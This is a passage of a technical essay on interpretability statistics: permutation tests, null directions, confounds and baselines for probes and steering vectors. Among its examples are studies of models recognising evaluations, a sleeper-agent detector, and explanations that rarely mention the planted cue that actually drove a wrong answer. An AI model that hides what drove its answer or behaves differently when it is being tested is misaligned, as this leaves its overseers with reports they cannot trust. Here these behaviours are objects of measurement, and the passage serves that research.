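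Swapping needs at least six pairs to give a p-value below 0.05. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the sides of n pairs, but reversing every pair in both the training and test sets reverses both the direction and the test labels, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. The real labelling therefore always ties with its mirror image, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, even if the researcher tries every assignment. That is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. With 200 pairs, the limit doesn't matter.

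### Null directions scored against the true labels

Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and score the probe against the true test labels, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did for their four concepts. Under the null hypothesis this choice makes no difference, because the training labels are exchangeable among themselves. But if the activations do contain the concept, the null scores can be far above or below 0.5.

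This happens because a random split rarely divides the true positives evenly. One group gets a few more of them, so the difference between the groups points slightly along the concept direction, or slightly against it. To estimate the effect, suppose that the two true classes are δ standard deviations apart along a unit vector u, and that activations within each class have a variance of 1 in D perpendicular directions, including u. A direction whose cosine with u is r has an AUROC on the true labels of

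Φ(rδ/√2)

The total variance along u is a² = 1 + δ²/4, because the gap between the classes adds to it. A difference in means fitted to shuffled labels inherits this larger variance along u, so its cosine with u is about

r = az / √(a²z² + D − 1)

where z is a standard normal number that changes with every shuffle. For D = 50, the formulas give:

| Distance between classes (δ) | Share of variance due to the concept | AUROC along u | Middle half of the null AUROCs |
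|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.92 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.998 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 10 | 33% | 1.00 | 0.001 to 0.999 |

In the middle row, the concept accounts for only 7% of the variance, but half of the meaningless directions score above 0.72 or below 0.28. In the bottom row, most of them classify almost all of the test set correctly or almost all of it incorrectly. The average is 0.5 in every row, so reporting only the average would hide this spread.

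More training data would not narrow the spread. The tilt towards the concept and the noise in the other directions shrink at the same rate, so the number of examples does not appear in the formula for r. Within-pair swaps can widen the spread, since they remove the variation that the pair shares. If δ = 4 and the cosine with u is 0.577, the standard deviation reported in *SteerCheck*, the AUROC would be 0.95, or 0.05 with the opposite sign.

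These extreme scores arise because the concept is prominent enough for many directions to pick it up, not because the procedure invents structure. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained the success of their sleeper-agent detector in the same way. Scoring against true labels is therefore a reasonable test of whether the fitted direction is better than a typical one. Shuffling the test labels too is a better test of whether the labels and activations are associated at all, and it brings the null scores back to around 0.5.

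### Scores below chance

Small balanced datasets can push null scores below 0.5 for a different reason. Suppose a researcher has ten positive and ten negative examples, and tests each one with a probe trained on the other 19. The probe finds no signal, so it predicts the fraction of positives in its training set. That fraction is 9/19 (0.474) when the test example is positive and 10/19 (0.526) when it is negative, so the probe's accuracy is 0%. The AUROC over the pooled scores is also 0.

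This happens because every extra positive in the training set leaves one fewer for the test set. In a balanced dataset of N examples labeled +1 and −1, the product of a training label and a test label averages −1/(N − 1) over all shuffles. Stratified folds, which each contain the same proportion of positives, remove the problem.

But folds that are stratified for the real labels usually won't be stratified after a shuffle. If the researcher keeps the old folds, the null scores can be too low, which makes the unaffected real score look better than it is. Drawing new stratified folds for each shuffle, or shuffling only within folds, fixes this. The two members of a contrast pair also have to stay in the same fold, for the reason given earlier.

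### Results from 2026

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, followed most of this procedure with very little data. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. Its response was a clarifying question in 42 cases and mostly a substantive answer in the rest. The probe used the 8,192 numbers in the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the response would be a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali used penalized logistic regression with five stratified folds, chose the penalty by another cross-validation inside each training set, and repeated the whole process on 200 label shuffles for every fourth layer. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

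Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onwards the score with real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels, giving a p-value of about 0.005. Layer 0 scored 0.63, and Jalal-Kamali does not list it among the layers that beat their null distributions. For 100 independent test examples, the textbook formula puts 0.63 about 2.6 standard deviations above chance. The shuffled scores evidently varied more than the formula predicts, perhaps because the training sets of the five folds overlap.

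Each layer had its own test, so the p-values don't account for the search over 20 layers. Multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the usual conservative correction, gives about 0.1. That result is high mostly because each test used only 200 shuffles, since 16 layers in a row beat all of their shuffles and the later ones scored at least 0.83. Comparing the best real layer with the best layer of each shuffle could have given a p-value of 0.005 for the whole search.

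The medical study introduced earlier, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, shows why the search over layers matters. It trained probes on 400 exam facts in textbook style and tested them on 100 other facts in four styles. Each fact appeared with a right and a wrong answer, and both versions were always in the same set. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which is well within sampling error of 0.5, since a single score on 200 test examples has a standard deviation of about 0.04. At the best layer, it averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style.

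The highest value, 0.622, was for Gemma-3-4B on patient-style questions. Real labels gave 0.736 for the same model and style, a margin of 0.11. The study shuffled only the training labels, which may have added to the spread of the null scores. It reports one value per combination, which is enough for a sanity check but not for a p-value.

With more test data, the choice of comparison hardly matters. *Knowing Before Answering* paired each of 2,391 questions with sufficient, insufficient and contradictory documents, and kept all three versions of a question in the same set. On its 1,435 test examples, the accuracy of random guessing among three classes has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy with shuffled labels varied by about that much for most models. The weakest probe trained on the real labels, on a model with 90 million parameters, had an accuracy of 0.69, which is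 15 standard deviations above the 0.328 ± 0.024 for shuffled labels. Shuffling the three labels within each question would have matched the design more closely, but it could hardly have changed the conclusion.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used random labels to check a more flexible probe. They wanted to know how early in its written reasoning DeepSeek-R1 settles on one of four answers. Their attention probe combines the activations of all tokens so far and learns how much to weight each one, whereas an ordinary linear probe reads the activation at a single token. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over positions in the reasoning, at each probe's best layer.

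| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Real | 87.98% |
| Linear | Real | 31.85% |
| Attention | Random | 28.24% |

Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28%, so the attention probe learned nothing useful from random labels. This control makes overfitting and leakage between the training and test sets unlikely explanations for the 88%. But even a probe that solved the questions by itself would fall to chance on random answers, so the control doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe reads out information from the model without doing extra computation of its own.

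The control is less informative about the linear probe. The linear probe scores 3.6 points higher than the random-label attention probe, but the standard deviation of such a score on 528 test questions could be as much as 2 points. The two probes also use different procedures, so a linear probe trained on random labels, with the same search over layers, would be a better comparison. However, Boppana and colleagues report that the linear probe beat chance mainly near the end of the reasoning, which luck would not readily explain.

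### What rejecting the null establishes

A small p-value is evidence that the labels and activations are associated, and that the procedure can use the association to predict labels for new examples. The association could come from the concept or from anything else that varies with the labels.

Jalal-Kamali tested one alternative explanation by training the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the responses. The probe still predicted the larger model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The requests that prompted clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and a small model can represent ambiguity too. Only the larger model's 14-point lead is therefore evidence of something particular to that model. Jalal-Kamali notes that some of this lead may also come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail.

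Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token vectors before the first layer had processed them, and a probe on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed around 50% throughout, so this result would easily pass a permutation test. But at that stage each vector depends only on its own token, so the probe could only have used information about which tokens the text contained, and finding the association hardly required a language model.

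The null hypothesis is arguably too easy to reject. Annotators assign labels by reading a text, and the activations preserve much of the same text, so labels and activations are almost never independent. With enough examples, even a trivial association becomes statistically significant. The test set for ambition has about 2,370 examples, so the standard deviation of chance accuracy is about one percentage point. An accuracy of 53% would be about three standard deviations above chance, but few people would think a probe with that accuracy detects ambition reliably.

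The test is more useful when data are scarce. With 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions, luck and overfitting are serious explanations for a high score, and a permutation test can make them implausible. In a large dataset, a failure to reject the null may be more informative. Abdelwahab and colleagues also probed the last token alone before the first layer, where accuracy was close to 50% even with the real labels. They expected this because the final token's vector at that point contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.

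## The intervention view: a meaningless direction should not produce the same effect

A permutation test can show that activations predict a concept's labels, but not that the model uses this information, since later layers may not depend on it. An intervention tests for use by editing the activations along the concept direction and measuring how the output changes. Almost any edit changes the output a little, so the control is the same edit along a meaningless direction.

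In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh describes an experiment in which a control intervention had nearly the same effect as the main one. The experiment copied activations into a model's run from another run whose prompt hinted at a certain answer. This moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. Activations from a prompt with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so the content of the hint barely mattered. The experiment had copied the activations into the wrong token positions. After a correction, the difference between the two hints' effects was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

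### Three meaningless directions

Let g be the gradient, with respect to the activation, of an output score such as the log-probability of one word minus that of another. Adding a small multiple α of a unit vector v to the activation changes the score by about α(g · v), so the typical size of g · v across null directions measures how strongly a null direction affects the score.

| Null direction | Average of (g · v)² |
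|---|---|
| Isotropic (all directions equally likely) | ‖g‖² / d |
| Matched to the activations' covariance Σ | about gᵀΣg / tr Σ |
| Difference in means with scrambled pair labels | about gᵀCg / tr C |

In the last row, C is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the pair differences.

The isotropic direction is usually the easiest to beat because it ignores how activations vary. In the earlier example, activations vary mainly along 50 of 4,096 axes. If g lies within those 50, the typical size of g · v is almost nine times as large for a covariance-matched direction as for an isotropic one.

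*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used isotropic directions as a control for detection. Its probe came from 16 contrast pairs, which told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, while the isotropic directions stayed near 0.5. The study concludes that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

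The control is too weak to support that conclusion. The average AUROC is 0.5 even if the two kinds of prompt lie far apart, as with the null directions scored against true labels earlier, so only the spread of the individual draws is informative. Benchmark prompts and user conversations also differ in topic, style and length. The study's better argument is that its 16 pairs match on all three. Randomly swapping sides within the pairs and refitting the direction would be a stricter test.

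Even a comparison with isotropic directions can reveal a weak result. The study also correlated the probe's scores with ratings of how clearly the model's response mentioned being tested. The probe's highest correlation at any layer exceeded that of the random directions in only two of the six models (0.188 against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124).

Steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, had a clearer effect. It raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points over the unsteered model, on a scale from 0 to 3. The added vectors could be as long as an average activation, and some made one model produce empty responses. Adding a vector of the same length along a null direction would therefore help separate the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the activations.

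For an ordinary difference in means, covariance-matched directions and directions from shuffled labels are almost interchangeable, because both take their covariance from Σ. With contrast pairs, they can differ greatly. What the two members of a pair share cancels in C but not in Σ, so C can emphasize directions that account for little of Σ but strongly affect the output.

### A cue that explanations rarely mention

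Eftekharizadeh's main experiment compares the covariance-matched and scrambled-label nulls. It tests whether a model's explanation of an answer uses the information that produced the answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a cue, "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. But their explanations attributed the answer to the cue at most 1.8% of the time in two models and 6.4% in the third.

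The model then had to explain why it chose X. In a second version of each prompt, the cue named another wrong option, X′, but the answer to be explained was still X. If c is the option that the cue names, the activation for question i is roughly

hᵢ(c) = aᵢ + βc + noise

where aᵢ depends on the question and βc on the cued option. Subtracting the two versions removes aᵢ:

dᵢ = hᵢ(X′) − hᵢ(X) = βX′ − βX + noise

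A least-squares fit over all training questions then estimates the option effects. Questions that contrast A with C and C with E also help estimate the difference between A and E. For a new question, the cue direction v is the estimated βX′ − βX, scaled to length 1. Eftekharizadeh had first tried a single direction for all questions, which failed on held-out data because the cue can name many different options.

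The edits apply to the last token of the question prompt, at the layer where the fit best predicts held-out contrasts. Choosing the layer this way avoids a search for the largest effect. There are two edits:

- Erasure removes the activation's component along v: h ← h − (h · v)v
- Replacement swaps in the component that the activation has under the other cue: h ← h + (h′ · v − h · v)v

Let p be the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, p* the probabilities after the edit, and p′ the probabilities when the cue names X′. With u = log p′ − log p, the effect is

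Δ = (p* − p) · u / (p′ − p) · u

so Δ is 1 if the edit moves the output as far towards the other cue's result as changing the cue does.

### The ratio test

For the scrambled-label null, the procedure randomly renames the options separately for each training question and refits the option effects to the same contrasts. If θ is the average effect of the cue direction and θ₀ that of the null direction, the specificity ratio is

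R = |θ₀| / |θ|

The upper end of the ratio's 95% interval must be below 0.50, a cut-off that Eftekharizadeh fixed before opening the test data. The interval for θ must also exclude zero, since otherwise the ratio divides by something close to zero. Finally, the null effect must lie between −0.10 and 0.10, which turned out to be easy to meet because no real effect exceeded 0.003.

The fit recovered the cue very well in all four models. R² is the share of the held-out contrasts' squared length that the fit predicted. An asterisk marks effects whose 95% interval excludes zero.

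| Model | R² | Effect of erasure | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | −0.00001 | 0.0001* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.0028* | 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | 0.0005* |

Erasure in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, which was reliably larger than that of the covariance-matched null in all three random repetitions. But directions from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the ratio test.

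Eftekharizadeh's conclusion that a geometry-matched control alone would not have rejected the result is true for the difference between the effects. Under the ratio rule, even the covariance-matched comparison failed in two of the three repetitions. The covariance-matched directions moved the output slightly the other way, by 0.0003 to 0.0010, but the ratio uses only the size of each effect, not its sign. The real direction still had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one in two repetitions, by 0.0011 each time. The evidence that part of the effect is cue-specific is therefore mixed, and whether the result passes depends on how large that part has to be.

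All these shares are fractions of an effect that is only about 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue. One likely reason it is so small is that the cue's words stayed in the prompt, where later tokens could still attend to them, while the edit changed one position in an early layer. The edits seldom affected the written explanation. In one repetition, 1,987 of this model's 2,010 text comparisons showed no difference.

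### What the scrambled direction still contains

Scrambling randomizes the option labels, but the null direction is still a weighted sum of real contrasts. With an R² of 0.95, the option effects account for about 95% of the contrasts' squared length, so the null direction should lie mostly in the small space where the model represents which option the cue names. Erasing it could remove real information about the cue. Such effects would not cancel over repeated draws, because erasing along v is the same operation as erasing along −v.

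If a scrambled direction reproduces 70% of the effect, the fitting procedure might create most of the effect regardless of the cue, or the explanation might depend on information about the cue that extends beyond the difference between X and X′. The covariance-matched directions have a small opposite effect, which fits the second possibility slightly better but doesn't rule out the first.

Scrambling also changed the structure of the fit, because the scrambled training data contrasted three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real data. The null could always estimate the contrast it needed, but the fits were not perfectly matched. Renaming the options in the same way for every question would preserve the number of pairs and how they overlap. The null direction would then be a real contrast between two other options, and the test would show whether the effect depends on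 the original pair.

### The size of the edit

A unit vector has a fixed length, but erasing along it removes h · v, which varies from one direction to another. An edit along the null direction can therefore be larger or smaller than the real one. *What Would Falsify It?* compares their sizes and reports the median size of the null edit divided by that of the real edit, with ranges over repetitions:

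| Model and edit | Scrambled labels | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, erasure | 0.79 to 1.10 | 0.79 to 1.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, erasure | 1.5 to 1.7 | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasure | 0.83 to 1.04 | about 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, erasure | 0.88 to 1.23 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacement | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction's success did not come from a larger edit. The covariance-matched comparison is less even, because its null edit was nearly twice as large.

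Replacement produced edits of unequal size in every model, partly by design. The procedure fits v to the difference between h′ and h, and replacement moves the activation by the component of that difference along v, so a direction that captures less of the difference produces a smaller edit.

The only result that passed was replacement in Llama-3.2-1B, which met every condition against both nulls in all three repetitions, with ratios of 0.16 to 0.23 for scrambled labels. However, the real edit was almost three times as large as the scrambled one, which complicates this result. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equal edits would give ratios of roughly 0.4 to 0.65, a range that includes the 0.50 limit. This correction is crude because it divides a ratio of average effects by a ratio of median sizes.

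Another possible explanation for the pass is that changing the cue from X to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, which stayed fixed at X. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both qualifications and did not rescale the edits afterwards. A final test on untouched data was also useful for this model. Erasure had a reliably positive effect of 0.0018 on the data used to check the design, but an effect of −0.0006 on the test data, with an interval that included zero.

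### Another concept as the control

A researcher can also compare a concept direction with one for a similar concept. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, did this for 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built each direction by subtracting the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. They then added it while the model read neutral prompts and measured

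log p(target words) − log p(control words)

For Paris, the target words included "Eiffel" and the control words were about Tokyo. A Paris direction passed if it raised the difference between the target and control words, the Tokyo direction lowered that difference, and five random directions did not raise it.

The Tokyo direction is a strong control because the same procedure produced it from a real concept. If both directions only pushed the model towards talking about cities, they would raise both log-probabilities and leave the difference between them about the same. Five random directions are a much weaker control, since a meaningless direction would have a larger effect than all five one time in six.

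Wu and colleagues also set the length of each edit to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. Without this step, the same coefficient had produced edits from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. This variation, together with a fixed layer and a cruder measure of the output, had made larger models look easier to steer.

The pass rate also depended on the choice of layer and strength. At one hand-picked setting, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed in five Qwen3 models. When the researchers chose the setting on some concepts and tested it on others, the pass rates rose to between 71% and 100%. The average effect was reliably positive in all 17 models, ranging from 4.5 to 29.4 units of log-probability.

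These effects are much better evidence of specificity than a comparison with random directions alone would be. They may still partly reflect word associations, because many of the sentences that define the Paris direction name Paris, and the score counts words associated with Paris. The direction could make those words more likely without otherwise representing the city. Wu and colleagues suggest building directions from sentences that leave out the name.

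### Different vectors with the same effect

A direction can beat every null and still not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that adding αv changes the model's output logits by αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then

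J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. If J has rank r, the possible v₀ fill a space with d − r dimensions. An experiment that observes only the output could not tell which of these vectors the model itself uses.

The argument holds only if r is smaller than d. The number of outputs doesn't guarantee this, because a model like Llama-3.1-8B has far more possible output tokens than activation dimensions. J also varies with the prompt, and v + v₀ has the same effect as v on every prompt only if v₀ has no effect on any of them. Many directions more plausibly have a very small effect than no effect.

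Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this idea by steering two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and then adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector. The average difference in the measured trait was 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, below their limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

This is roughly what the isotropic calculation predicts, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions has little effect on most outputs, even if it isn't in an exact null space. The size of the change also depends on the original vector's length, because adding a unit vector barely changes a much longer one. The agreement didn't hold in every case. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations in a separate test on familiar kinds of prompt.

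Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference-in-means vector with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a cosine of −0.54, but the resulting sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They see this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much, whatever their directions.

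The theoretical point doesn't invalidate null directions as a control. The vector v + v₀ works only because it contains v, since v₀ alone would do nothing. If v and v₀ are perpendicular and equally long, v and v + v₀ have the same effect even though their cosine is only 0.71. So if an ambition direction has a larger effect than every null direction, and confounds are excluded, a researcher can say that the effect depends on ambition, but not that the model represents ambition along exactly that line.

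### Probes for detection only

Some researchers only want to detect a concept, and a direction can be useful for detection without affecting the model's behaviour. The sleeper-agent detector described earlier would be useful if it reliably flagged triggered behaviour in new conversations, even if editing the activations along its direction changed nothing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* separately measures detection, what the model writes about being tested, and the effect of steering. Its probe detected test prompts in every model but hardly predicted which responses would mention a test.

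This is a good reply to the demand that every probe pass an intervention test. But a detector still has to track the right variable, and null directions may not reveal whether it does. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models to answer maths problems and questions about film actors, and then to judge whether their own answers were correct. The informative cases are correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct. A correctness probe should give the correct answers higher scores.

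Lu fitted a difference in means between correct and incorrect answers on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The labels used for fitting did not include the models' judgements, but models endorse correct answers more often than incorrect ones, so the difference in means also reflects self-judgement.

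A small calculation shows how this can reverse the ranking. Write an activation as a·o·u + b·s·w, where o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and s is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Let u and w be perpendicular unit vectors. If the model endorses 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, the difference in means is 2au + 0.8bw. On this direction, the wrong but endorsed answers outscore the correct but rejected ones by

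1.6b² − 4a²

which is positive if self-judgement moves the activations about 1.6 times as far as correctness does.

Lu then estimated separate directions for the two variables. On the conflicting cases, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict on the other subject with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it tended to rank the answers the wrong way round. This pattern was stronger than the null results in all 16 comparisons with shuffled labels and random directions of similar length. The nulls ruled out an arbitrary direction, but only the conflicting cases showed which variable the probe followed. Lu only read activations in this experiment and left interventions to later work. A probe that follows self-judgement, if used to catch a model's mistakes, would fail on those the model confidently judges correct.

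### What a failed intervention shows

A failed intervention test is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept elsewhere. In the cue study, information about the cue could have reached the explanation through another token position, a later layer or a nonlinear code that editing one direction leaves intact. Eftekharizadeh therefore records a failure as "not established" for the route tested, and does not conclude that explanations don't depend on the cue.

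The edit may also be too weak to produce a visible change. In Qwen3-1.7B, changing the cue clearly affected the answers, but erasing the cue direction had no measurable effect on the explanation. Stronger edits can produce a change, but trying strengths until one works is another search that inflates the result. A researcher can instead choose the strength on separate data, as Wu and colleagues did, and choose it the same way for the null directions.

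## What shuffled labels leave untested

Suppose a direction found with the real labels scores higher than any the researcher finds with meaningless labels. On the statistical view, this is evidence that the labels and activations are associated, whatever the reason. Supporters of the other views want to know the reason, and shuffled labels help much less with that.

### Why a confound passes as easily as the concept

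Suppose the ambitious characters in the researcher's sentences tend to mention money. Let y be +1 for an ambitious sentence and −1 for any other, and let z be +1 if the sentence mentions money and −1 if it doesn't. Half the sentences are ambitious, half mention money, and the correlation between y and z is ρ. If the activations are

x = a·y·u + b·z·w + noise

for some vectors u and w, the difference in means is about

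2a·u + 2ρb·w

If the model doesn't represent ambition, a is zero and the direction only tracks money. With little noise, the direction still classifies (1 + ρ)/2 of new sentences correctly, which is 80% for ρ = 0.6. Shuffled labels are unrelated to both ambition and money, so the null scores centre on 50% whether or not a is zero. A direction for money can therefore pass the test as easily as one for ambition.

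Passing the shuffled-label test is still weak evidence that the activations represent the concept, because it makes another explanation less likely. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that the procedure would do well on any labels, a 50% chance that only a confound is responsible, and a 30% chance that the activations represent the concept. If the probe would pass 5% of the time under the first explanation and always under the other two, passing raises the probability that the activations represent the concept from 30% to 37% but leaves the odds of concept to confound at 3 to 5.

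With few examples and many dimensions, the researcher might start with an 80% chance that the procedure is to blame and divide the remaining 20% in the same 3 to 5 ratio. Passing would raise the concept's probability substantially, from 7.5% to about 31%, but no number of shuffles could raise it above 3/8, or 37.5%.

This problem has come up in research on benchmark contamination. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses a probe that Liu and colleagues built to detect whether a model saw a text during training. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, a dataset that compares Wikipedia texts from before and after the model's training cutoff. Texts from different periods also differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues showed that a classifier with no access to the model could separate them well. When Liu and colleagues used texts from a single dataset, their probe reached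 only 0.540 for texts the model had seen once and 0.519 for texts it had seen twice. The confound may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests used different models and a model may barely remember a text it has seen once or twice. But shuffled labels would average 0.5 in all of these tests, so they would not reveal the confound.

### Emotions and the words that express them

The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* beat shuffled labels by 53 points but beat a word-frequency classifier, which scored 54.6%, by only 9. The word-frequency classifier's gain over chance was 83% of the probe's. The study gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of the ten emotions, and held out 800 for testing.

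A probe on the input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer, reached 54.5%. It is no coincidence that this nearly equals the word-frequency result. If token j has the embedding eⱼ and makes up a share fⱼ of a text, the average embedding is Σⱼ fⱼeⱼ, and a probe with weights w gives the text the score

w · Σⱼ fⱼeⱼ = Σⱼ fⱼ(w · eⱼ)

The embedding probe's score is a weighted sum of token frequencies, so the probe is also a word-frequency classifier, with some restrictions on its weights. The two baselines are therefore largely redundant.

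The remaining nine points are unlikely to be luck. Treating the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on 800 test texts. However, the average hides large differences between emotions. The study also trained a separate probe and a separate word-frequency classifier for each pair of emotions, with these results:

| Pair | Probe | Word frequencies |
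|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |

For afraid and terrified, the probe's 60.3% accuracy is more than five standard deviations above the 50% expected from shuffled labels, so it would easily pass a permutation test. But the word-frequency classifier does at least as well. These emotions are so similar that the labels may be inconsistent, which would limit any classifier. For furious and grateful, the probe makes less than half as many errors as the word-frequency classifier.

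The nine-point margin also applies to logistic regression. For its later analysis of the model's responses, the study uses a different set of directions, each the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all ten. A classifier that assigns each text to the emotion with the nearest average reached only 52.1%, slightly below the word-frequency classifier. Averaging is a simpler procedure than logistic regression, so these directions may still contain information beyond vocabulary. A fair baseline would assign each text to the emotion with the nearest average word frequencies.

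*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used both kinds of baseline to study judgements of blame, with probes that predicted, for example, whether someone in a story had acted intentionally. The probes beat the shuffled-label baseline in all five models. The study reports that they also beat a classifier that used short character sequences from the story, but only in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where they did so across most layers.

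Even in those three models, the comparison gives the probe two advantages over the text classifier. The probe used the activation just before the model gave its verdict, after the model had reasoned about the story in writing. That reasoning may state outright that the character acted on purpose, and the activation probably also reflects the coming verdict, which tends to depend on intention. The study also probed the last input token, before the model had written anything.

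### What training adds

Probe results can also be compared with results from the same architecture before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for three tasks and compared each result with results from 100 randomized networks.

The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using BERT's activations averaged over all the tokens in a text. With 1,000 texts and ten-fold cross-validation, every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks, although the later layers came closer to beating them.

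Random networks can do well here because their input still contains the words. If each word has its own random vector, averaging the vectors over a text gives a random compression of its word frequencies, from which a probe can learn that "awful" occurs mostly in negative reviews. Random layers change these vectors but don't erase all the differences between words. The random-weights baseline is therefore similar to the word-frequency baseline, but it also includes the effects of the network's architecture.

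The second task was to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences, again with BERT. Only the middle layers beat the randomized networks, and their margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much training BERT increased the probe's accuracy, so a layer could contain plenty of information about parts of speech and still show no increase.

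For the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the randomized scores, an improvement the paper describes as slight. The scores of the randomized networks must have varied very little, so even a small gap spans many standard deviations.

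The baseline kept the model's trained embeddings, which evidently contain a good deal of geography, perhaps because names from the same region share tokens. The baseline score includes that information, so the result measures only what the trained layers add. If the researchers had also randomized the embeddings, the baseline would probably have been lower and the apparent benefit of training larger.

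A probe that does better on a trained network than on a randomized one may still rely on a confound. For example, training could make mentions of money easier to decode without making ambition easier to decode. For someone who only wants to detect a concept, it may not matter whether the information came from training.

### When success and the output label coincide

An intervention can also succeed because of a confound. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026), the confound was the model's own answer. Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", which makes the pair an "entailment", while "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob", which makes that pair a "contradiction".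 The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7% of the entailment problems right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation in failures from the average in successes, and added the result to layer 13 of the model's 16 layers. Accuracy rose from 0 to 100% when they did this only for contradictions. But on 500 entailment problems, the same change lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

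A simple formula explains how this could happen. Let o be +1 if the model outputs "entailment" and −1 if it outputs "contradiction", and let t be +1 or −1 for the correct label in the same way. The model succeeds when o and t match, so their product is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Write the activation as

x = a·o·u + b·t·w + c·(o·t)·s

where s is the direction for success. Among contradictions, every success has o = −1 and every failure has o = +1, so successes minus failures gives

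−2a·u + 2c·s

The first term pushes the model towards the word "contradiction", whether or not that answer is correct. For entailment problems, the same subtraction gives 2a·u + 2c·s. Averaging the two results cancels the output-label term and leaves 2c·s.

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by class. This requires both correct and incorrect answers to entailment and contradiction problems. But the model got about 31 entailment problems wrong and no contradictions right, so there were no correct contradictions to use. According to the paper's appendix, these came instead from prompts with worked examples, which introduces another difference between the successes and failures.

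In the main text, however, almost all the successes are entailment problems and almost all the failures are contradictions. The model would then have output "entailment" in both groups, so its output could not explain the difference between them. The appendix's description, in which both groups contain only contradictions, fits the results better.

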